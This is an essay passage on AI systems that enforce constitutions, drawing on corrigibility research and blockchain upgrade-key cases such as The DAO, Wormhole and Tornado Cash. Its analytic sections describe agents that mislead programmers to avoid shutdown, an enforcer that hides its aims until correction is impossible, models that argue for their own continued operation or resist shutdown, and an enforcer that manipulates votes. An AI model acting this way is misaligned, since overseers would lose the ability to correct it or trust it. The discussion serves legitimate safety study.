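Gallow tests the argument with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. He does find a bias towards preserving its desires, but thinks such biases are at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.

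Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. So the fifth premise might not hold for an enforcer if resisting would damage the society it was supposed to protect.

Founders would choose an AI enforcer's goal, though, rather than pick one at random. If they wanted a lasting constitution, they would choose a goal about the distant future, which fits the premises unusually well. If they instead built an enforcer to decide current cases by whatever rules are currently in force, its goal would not depend on what the rules are later. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) describes an extreme case, a system whose goal is to be shut down. If it could reach its own off-button, it would press it. Such a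 system would be a poor enforcer, but it is a clear example of an agent that does not protect itself.

Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so an action that serves one goal may not serve the others. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that cared about the outcome would take that evidence seriously.

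This is a good reply for an AI system that cares about the people making the request, but a weaker one for a system whose founders expected later generations to lose their way. Such a system might take a popular demand for amendment as a sign of the decline it was meant to prevent.

Some evidence suggests that training also matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that language models trained to value their continued operation argued for it in new situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that models in current use usually comply with authorised requests to shut down, but that the rate of non-compliance varies by model and setting, and no model complied in every scenario. Stopping work is a smaller concession than accepting a new goal, so this finding is only indirect evidence about how an AI enforcer would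 behave.

### Building an agent that accepts correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite having reasons to resist. At a minimum, it would let them alter it or switch it off and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety devices, or at least report the fault. Any new systems it built would also have to accept correction.

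To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a single shutdown button and set five conditions. The agent should stop when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button, and none to press the button itself or get someone else to. It should build only successors that also obey the button. Otherwise, it should do its ordinary work well.

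An obvious approach is to give the agent points for working while nobody has pressed the button, and points for shutting down once somebody has. Suppose its work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can mislead its programmers to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Misleading them takes effort, which reduces the value of its work to 95 points. Its average scores are as follows.

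| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Mislead them to avoid shutdown | Mislead them to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the agent gets no points for shutting down, it does best to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it gets 200 points, it does best to get them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves its programmers alone only when it gets nearly the same reward for shutting down as for continuing, and the less it loses by misleading them, the closer the two rewards have to be.

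Designers could try to keep the payoffs equal, so that the agent is indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no particular reason to keep the button working.

Soares and colleagues also doubted two simpler remedies. The first is to penalise deception, but the agent would then look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception had missed. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure what produces it, might willingly learn which drugs work best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. None of the proposals they examined met all five conditions, and they described the problem as "wide-open".

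Later work has solved parts of the problem under particular assumptions. The Off-Switch Game, a well-known result from 2017, concerns an AI system that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The system accepts shutdown because the person's request is evidence that stopping is best. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this result may not hold when the system and the person have only partial information, and that it assumes the system already has the right aim. The paper proposes a method for converting any goal into one under which the system accepts updates.

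*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across a broad class of decision problems. This does not rule out agents with several strictly ranked aims, such as an agent that puts obeying a shutdown command first.

Thorstad discusses another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. In small simulated worlds, the agents largely learned this and still collected coins efficiently in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that they gave up too much. When an agent could earn more time, and so collect more coins, it did so in only about half of cases, however many coins were on offer.

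An enforcer trained this way might have a worse fault than wasting coins. If it didn't care how long it ran, it might not bother to protect itself from somebody who planned to destroy it. Founders would presumably want it to resist attackers and yield to legitimate reformers, so it would need to know which were which. (Who should have the authority to correct it is a separate question.)

Corrigibility is therefore useful to founders whether or not they want their constitution to be permanent. Founders who want permanence would want the enforcer to accept corrections only from them, and only during testing, while other founders would want it to keep accepting corrections from later generations. If no one works out how to make the enforcer corrigible, both groups might be unable to correct even their own mistakes.

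### Delay as a condition of reversal

Even an enforcer that accepts correction could do a lot of harm before anyone corrected it, because people need time to notice a mistake, agree on a remedy and carry it out. As Buterin pointed out in his July 2016 essay, The DAO's money could be rescued only because of the fund's long delays. The delays left time for debate and kept the stolen ether in one place. If the thief could have sold it on the first day, it would have spread to innocent buyers. The operators could then have recovered it only by taking it from those buyers or by erasing everyone's transactions since the theft, as the validators of Cronos did in 2026. Each day of debate would have added more transactions to erase.

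Other thefts have left no such interval. In April 2022 an attack cost Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued dollar-linked tokens, about $182 million. The thief borrowed roughly a billion dollars, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the project's votes, passed a proposal that handed over its funds, and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk's rules required a day's wait before an emergency vote could take effect, and the proposal had been public for that long, but nobody had recognised what it would do. A delay is useful only if somebody examines the pending action and can stop it.

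An AI enforcer could shorten the interval much further. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues observe that transistors send signals orders of magnitude faster than human neurons, and expect AGI to think much faster than people. If it thought a thousand times faster, each copy of the enforcer could do 33 days' worth of thinking, the time between the DAO theft and the fork, in about 48 minutes. Its robots would still have to move at ordinary speeds, but it could plan an operation and issue every order before its opponents had time to meet. Some of the results, such as any killings, would also be permanent, unlike a lost balance, which operators can restore.

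Founders could write mandatory delays into the constitution, and an aligned enforcer would observe them like any other rule. The founders would have to allow for emergencies, since a sixty-day wait would be too long if somebody were releasing a virus. One solution is to let the enforcer restrain people immediately but forbid it to do anything irreversible until the waiting period is over. For example, it could seize a laboratory at once but would have to wait before destroying it. Sui's validators followed this order when they froze the stolen tokens and then voted on moving them.

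Literal code also handles waiting periods well. Buterin suggested in his essay proving mathematically that a program cannot take a certain action in less than seven days. An enforcer that read the constitution by its purpose might decide that a particular wait served no purpose, but a timer would run regardless. However, the proof would cover only actions taken through that program, and an enforcer determined to act sooner might be able to send its robots without using it.

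People would also have to read the pending decisions. If an institution made a million decisions a day and had 10,000 human reviewers who each needed a day per decision, they could examine 1% of the total. It would make more sense to reserve long delays for a few important matters, such as lethal force or a change to the stored interpreter. AI systems could help review the rest, though the reviewers might then miss any flaw those systems shared with the enforcer.

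A delay gives time to the enforcer as well as to the people who might correct it. This made no difference in 2016 because The DAO's program could not use the time. But if an AI enforcer ran at a thousand times human speed and resisted correction, a sixty-day delay would give each copy of it the equivalent of 164 years to prepare for whatever people might decide. Mandatory delays therefore protect well against an enforcer that makes honest mistakes, but poorly against one that tries to prevent its own correction.

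### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Delay can also work against reformers if someone uses the time to become harder to remove. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a world government whose leaders can secure a high probability of staying in power for 10 years. During those years, they make it very likely that they will stay for another 20. In those 20, they develop the means to stay for 40 more, and so on. They don't need a plan for permanent rule, or the technology for it, when they begin.

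This is powerful because the periods get longer. Suppose the leaders have a 95% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasted ten years, they would have only an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. If the first lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years, and the chance of surviving them all is 42%. If the risk of failure also halves each time, starting from 5%, the leaders have about a 90% chance of never losing power. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the argument requires each period of security to produce a longer or safer one, since a government that only renewed its position for ten years at a time would probably fall.

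Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 is an example of the first step. It let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and was due to lapse after four years. By that July the government had banned every party except the Nazi Party. When the act came up for renewal in 1937, nobody who might have voted against it was left in parliament.

People might take the first step toward a permanent institution for benign reasons. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and a government might introduce mass surveillance as a temporary protection against them. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AGI greatly sped up wars and changes of power, leaders might need a much more stable system just to live out their natural lives in safety. They would then have done much of the work, such as restructuring the government so that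 it could continually check its AI systems, and making the system last ten times longer might take little more. For such reasons, MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make an institution permanent.

Early mistakes might interrupt this process. A new enforcer would be least reliable in its early years, when people still had the most power over it. The DAO was only 48 days old when the thief exposed its flaw, and within another five weeks its rules no longer controlled the money. Political entrenchment can fail just as early. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law in a late-evening broadcast. Members of parliament got past soldiers and police and voted to end it about two and a half hours later. The president gave way before dawn. The members succeeded partly because many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. AI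 enforcers loyal to the president could have sealed the building before his broadcast ended.

People will reverse a mistake only if they notice it in time. Some mistakes would not appear for generations, like a religious constitution that nobody minds until the faith has died out. A misaligned enforcer might also hide its aims. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Its real goal would show up too late for people to act on, whereas honest blunders would tend to show up early. A few years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe to give an enforcer more power.

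Founders might also respond to an early failure by repairing the enforcer. Developers learned from The DAO to write safer contracts, and few gave up on smart contracts. An AI-enforced institution that survived a frightening first year might end up with better enforcers and more public support for tight control. Early mistakes make reversal more likely mainly when they turn people against the whole arrangement, as the deaths of innocent people might.

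MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that people could use the same step-by-step process to keep their options open. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for a month, then decide whether it needed another month. Or representatives of every country might spend a month writing a constitution that they would renegotiate after a year. A short commitment is easier to agree on than a long one, and people will know more by the time they decide whether to renew it.

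One reader replied that the two cases differ because leaders who want power still want it at the end of each period, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about reflecting. The reader also pointed out that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could turn into lock-in. Whether a one-year constitution avoids this depends less on its written end date than on who controls the police and the army when the year is over. If AI enforcers control them and aim to keep that constitution in force, they would have a reason to make sure the negotiators renew it.

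## Amendment clauses, upgrade keys and outside authorities

Founders who want later generations to be able to change the rules could make the amendment procedure part of what the enforcer upholds. The enforcer would then have a reason to help people who followed the procedure and to stop anyone who tried to get around it. In 2016, by contrast, Ethereum's operators had to improvise a rescue, because nothing in The DAO's program or in Ethereum's rules provided for one.

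An improvised change to the rules succeeds if the enforcer can't prevent it, so more capable enforcers should make improvising harder. But they could make built-in procedures for changing the rules more reliable, because a change made that way succeeds if the enforcer accepts it as legitimate. For instance, an enforcer could refuse to obey a government that had cancelled an election. Blockchain developers have created several built-in change procedures, and courts have begun to test them.

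### Proxies, keyholders and delays

The code of a smart contract normally can't change once it is on the blockchain. Developers who may want to change it later therefore split the program in two. Users send transactions to a "proxy" contract, which forwards each request to a second contract containing the rules. To upgrade the program, somebody points the proxy at a different rules contract. The address that users see stays the same, so they may not notice the change.

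The exchange Uniswap did not use a proxy. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* explains that Uniswap's developers released each version as a separate set of contracts, and that the old versions will keep working for as long as Ethereum does. Users who dislike a new version can keep using an old one. A proxy would have let the developers retire the old versions.

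The controller of a proxy can be one person with a private key, token holders who vote, or a group in which a set number of members must sign. Requiring fewer signatures makes it easier to act in an emergency, but also easier for a thief or a minority of members to take control. The lending service Oasis had twelve keyholders and required four signatures, while Arbitrum's Security Council requires nine out of twelve. If each member independently has a 70% chance of being reachable and willing in an emergency, Oasis would get its four signatures 99.8% of the time, but Arbitrum would get its nine only about half the time. But a thief would need to steal only four of Oasis's keys, and four keyholders could make a change over the objections of the other eight.

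Many projects also impose a delay, so that an upgrade takes effect days after keyholders approve it and users who dislike the change can take their assets out first. But a delay also warns thieves and leaves newly discovered flaws unfixed, so some projects let an emergency council act at once. Founders can limit such a council, for example by letting it pause a program but not move anyone's money, or by making its decisions lapse unless token holders confirm them. Arbitrum's council could replace core contracts outright, so its members' judgement was the main limit on what they did in April 2026.

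### Strong and weak smart contracts

Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) classifies smart contracts by the cost of revoking or modifying them. A contract is weak if a court can alter it fairly easily after it has started to run, and strong if altering it would cost so much that it would make no sense for a court to try. Courts facing a strong contract are "helpless" after the event.

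Raskin imagines a contract to mow a lawn, in which a sensor measures the grass and a program controls the payment. This is a weak contract, because a court can still excuse the person hired to mow. But if a device in that person's brain caused crippling pain whenever the lawn went unmowed, the court's permission to stop mowing would be useless.

Courts can also punish people connected with a machine. Raskin describes how Richard Carlile, a nineteenth-century British bookseller, tried to avoid prosecution for blasphemous books by selling them through a kind of vending machine. The buyer turned a dial to the title and put in the money, and the book dropped down. Carlile hoped nobody could prove who had sold it, but the court convicted both him and his employee.

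The same program can be strong for one authority and weak for another, because the distinction depends on how hard it is for each authority to change the program. In July 2016 The DAO's program was strong for any court, since no court could have ordered thousands of operators around the world to install new software, but it was weak for the operators acting together because they could install that software themselves. An AI-enforced constitution might similarly be impossible for its citizens to alter but easy for whoever could retrain the AI.

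### The Wormhole recovery

In February 2022 a thief took 120,000 tokens, worth over $320 million, from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. A year later, much of the money was securing loans in two accounts, called vaults, at Oasis. Nine minutes after opening the larger vault, the thief had switched on an automatic stop-loss, which limits losses if prices fall. This gave Oasis's automation program permission to act on the vault. Smith, in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*, calls this the thief's critical mistake, because four of Oasis's keyholders could replace that program.

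According to an Oasis statement quoted by the newsletter writer Molly White, a group of friendly hackers told the company on 16 February 2023 that it could recover the assets. On 21 February the High Court of England and Wales ordered it to do so. Smith traces what happened on the blockchain that day:

1. Four keyholders added an outside address to their group.
2. Whoever controlled that address set the delay on upgrades to zero.
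3. They replaced the automation program, along with the program that checked permissions.
4. They used the replacements to move the thief's assets and debts into new vaults.
5. They restored the original programs and left the group, 1 hour and 53 minutes after joining it.

The assets were worth about $225 million, or $140 million after repaying the loans. Kobre & Kim (2024), the law firm that brought the case, acted for a company that had replaced Wormhole's stolen tokens. Because nobody knew who the thief was, the lawyers served the court papers through a link in digital tokens sent to wallets the thief had used. A New York court ruled for the company in March 2024, and the company received the assets that July, when they were worth more than $400 million.

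Oasis stressed that its access to the vaults had existed only to protect users' assets, according to CoinDesk (2023), but the thief was also a user. Oasis's keyholders had designed the key for one purpose and a court found another, so people can also use a power built into a system to make changes its designers didn't plan. The delay didn't protect the thief, because the keyholders could switch it off without waiting. If changes to the delay had also been subject to it, the thief would have had time to withdraw.

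### Software that nobody controls

In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments on Ethereum harder to trace, gave up the keys that let them update it. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If many people use the pool, observers can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. The developers gave up their keys in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and from then on nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the service's contracts.

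In August 2022 the US Treasury prohibited dealings with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The law allowed the Treasury to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody could stop people from using Tornado Cash's pool contracts. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from these contracts, but Willett replied that any fees came from a separate contract that its developers could still change.

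The pools kept working despite the ban. The North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Strangers could also use the pools to send ether to people who had not agreed to receive it, which might make the recipients liable.

The ruling is only about the wording of a statute, which Willett suggested Congress might update. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning would not seem to apply to organisations that keep some control over their networks. But Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* reports that some legislation requires decentralised organisations to make their contracts upgradeable, which could expose those contracts to sanctions.

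Congress could make the pools illegal, but the contracts would keep running. Governments could still punish people, as in Carlile's case. Dutch authorities arrested one Tornado Cash developer, and US prosecutors charged two others.

A court order works only if someone can obey it. Oasis's keyholders could, so the court recovered the money. With Tornado Cash, only Ethereum's operators could have changed the pools, through another fork, and no court could compel them all. An AI enforcer could read a court order and carry it out itself, so founders could give an outside court authority over the institution without giving anyone a key. But the court couldn't fine or imprison an enforcer that ignored it, so the court's authority would depend entirely on the enforcer's goal.

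### The power to retrain an AI enforcer

The nearest counterpart of an upgrade key is the power to retrain, replace or switch off the AI enforcer, but this power would be harder to use. When keyholders upgrade a smart contract, the operators' computers run the new code, and the old code cannot prevent this. In an AI-enforced institution, the AI that the keyholders wanted to replace might control the machines guarding the data centre. Unless the keyholders had forces of their own, they could use their power only if the AI were corrigible, meaning that it did not resist being changed or shut down.

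Retraining is also less exact than a code upgrade. Oasis's temporary code did what its programmers had written, and they restored the original within two hours. Retraining adjusts a very large number of weights at once, and developers find out what has changed mainly by testing the result. They might train an enforcer to tolerate gambling and not notice that it had also become more tolerant of fraud.

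Keyholders would have to update every copy of the enforcer as well. If they retrained nine of ten copies, the tenth might conclude that the others had become disloyal. MacAskill proposes guarding against value drift by reloading an original AGI to check its successors, but the original would likewise report a lawful amendment as drift unless it too had a goal that allowed for amendments.

Switching the enforcer off avoids these difficulties, but if all the police are AI systems, it leaves a country without police. Keyholders might put up with a great deal before doing that.

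### The dispute over Anthropic's control of Claude

A court case from 2026 shows why a state might not want a private developer to have this kind of power. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, refused to relax contract terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In March the US Department of War excluded Claude from its supply chain. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

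According to the judgment, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, partly by training it to follow a written constitution of principles and values. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. After a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, the department could no longer be sure that the model would do what the department needed. The majority accepted that this was a supply-chain risk under a law about people who might "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

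Anthropic had argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA criticises the ruling and quotes the majority's view that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. A month earlier, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the federal court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. It found unconstitutional retaliation and called the government's record "slim". Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

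The dispute was about a supplier that the government could replace. A state whose police and army were AI systems would have far more reason to worry about who could change those systems. It could take that power from the developer by taking over the model's weights and training them itself, or try to remove the power altogether by freezing the model so that nobody could alter it. But a frozen model would keep any restrictions the developer had already trained into it, and would go on refusing the same tasks.

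Giving the power to the state has a different drawback. Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI systems refuse to help with coups, but a government that controlled the training could remove the refusal before attempting one. A state could also influence models through laws about what developers must train into them. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, thinks alignment work has the most leverage in the documents that encode a model's values, but warns that US rules on their contents would face obstacles under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

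Governments can already reach some models through their developers, much as the English court reached the vaults through Oasis. Masnick (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on them. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like Tornado Cash, because a court can order the developer to stop distributing it, but the developer can't recall the copies that other people already have.

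### Stable against everything except votes

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its enforcers would protect the voting procedure and accept its result, and they might do this better than people have. Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act in 1933 by the required two-thirds majority, but the government had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. AI enforcers loyal to the procedure could have freed the missing members and kept the stormtroopers outside.

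If amendments are decided by vote, the enforcer needs to know who counts as a voter. Suppose 60 million voters oppose an amendment and 40 million support it. If AI systems can vote, the supporters could win by making a little over 20 million copies of a system that agrees with them. Founders could allow only humans to vote, but that would exclude AI systems even if they have interests worth protecting. Alternatively, founders could require a voter and its copies to share one vote, so that copying gained nothing. The enforcer would then have to decide how different a copy must be before it counts as a separate voter.

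MacAskill thinks people may learn to choose the preferences of AI systems and children. If they do, a government could design voters instead of copying them. Voters designed to like the constitution would vote freely and sincerely to keep it, and officials could count the votes honestly and find nothing wrong.

Ordinary manipulation might be enough to defeat an amendment when the vote is close. If an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes and has 70%, persuading one supporter in twenty to vote against it cuts its share to 66.5%, and it fails. An enforcer that wanted to keep the existing rules would have a reason to do this, and could do it easily if it chose what news people saw. Founders could forbid manipulation, but someone would have to distinguish it from honest argument, and an enforcer that did so would be judging its own conduct.

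Voters might also use the amendment clause to abolish the clause itself. Alston's *Constitutions and Blockchains* notes that scholars have long struggled with the paradox of self-amendment. The Danish jurist Alf Ross, for example, thought it absurd that a rule could authorise another rule that contradicted it. Programmers can do the equivalent in code without difficulty. Tornado Cash's developers used their power over the pools to end that power, and could not restore it afterwards.

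Over a long period, a step that people can take but never reverse becomes likely even if each generation is reluctant to take it. Suppose there is an election every four years, with a 1% chance each time that voters abolish the amendment clause. After a thousand years, the chance that the clause still exists is about 8%. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one.

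Founders who want their rules to stay open to change may therefore have to make the amendment clause permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. But voters could keep the clause and still make it useless by passing other amendments, for example ones that require a 99% majority or give the vote to only a thousand families. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to interpret the clause by its purpose and reject some amendments that a majority had properly approved.

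### Rigid and flexible constitutions

National constitutions offer a much longer record of amendment rules than blockchains do. Alston reports research by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton that links flexible constitutions with longer survival. The explanation is that a constitution that is hard to amend fits its society less and less well, until people replace it. But a constitution that any majority can change at any time does little to limit that majority.

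This is a correlation, and peaceful countries may find it easier both to amend their constitutions and to keep them. Constitutions can also adapt without formal amendment when judges interpret their words differently. Alston thinks blockchains need easy amendment less than countries do, because users who dislike the rules can leave easily. Leaving a country is much harder, which Alston thinks is largely why all national constitutions allow for amendment.

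The convention of 1787 broke the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen states to agree to any change. It declared that the replacement, the US Constitution, would take effect among the states that approved it once nine had done so. Rhode Island, which had not sent delegates, could have blocked the change under the old rule, and AI enforcers aligned with the Articles would have let it do so.

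The link between constitutional flexibility and survival probably doesn't carry over to an AI-enforced institution. Rigid constitutions have not lasted as long because people could improvise a replacement. If AI enforcers could prevent that, rigidity would no longer endanger the constitution. Founders who wanted permanence would then have less reason to include an amendment clause, even though citizens would need one more, because they could no longer replace a constitution that had stopped suiting them.

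### Treaties without a keyholder

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival states might build an AI to enforce a compromise between them. These states would have a particular reason to avoid amendment clauses, because each would want to be sure that the other could not change the terms.

Suppose two countries, North and South, limit their weapons this way. If only North can retrain the enforcer, South still relies on North's promise. If both must approve any change, neither can cheat alone, but each can try to pressure the other into approving one. North could threaten to cut off South's trade until South agreed to new terms, or bribe the official who held South's key. If nobody had a key, such threats would achieve nothing, because South could not give in. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being unable to concede can be an advantage in bargaining.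 Each country may therefore prefer that nobody have a key, even if it would trust itself with one.

The drawback is that the two countries can't correct a mistake even when they agree about it. Suppose their treaty bans a kind of chemical plant because it could produce weapons, and doctors later discover that the same plants could make a cure for a new disease. Both governments would want to change the treaty, but the enforcer would go on destroying the plants.

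Whether a key is worth having depends on how the countries weigh these dangers. If they expect a 10% chance of a mistake that costs them $1 trillion and a 2% chance of a coerced amendment that costs $10 trillion, their average loss is $100 billion without a key and $200 billion with one, so they would reject the key. If the chance of a mistake were 30%, they would want it. If a treaty lasts for centuries, many situations will arise that its drafters never considered, which is a reason to keep some way to amend it.

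They could also make a key harder to abuse, for example by requiring both signatures for any change and delaying it for five years, during which either country could withdraw its approval. North would then have to keep up its threat for five years. The same delay would have to apply to any change in the delay itself, or the countries would repeat Oasis's mistake.

A treaty could instead end after thirty years unless both countries renewed it. This needs no key, because the enforcer's goal includes the end date. But a country that expected to be stronger by then might refuse to renew, and both would have reason to prepare for the end of the limits. Many countries would want to avoid that risk by making the treaty permanent. If a court in South later found a permanent treaty unconstitutional, it could order the government to withdraw, but the government would have no way to obey.
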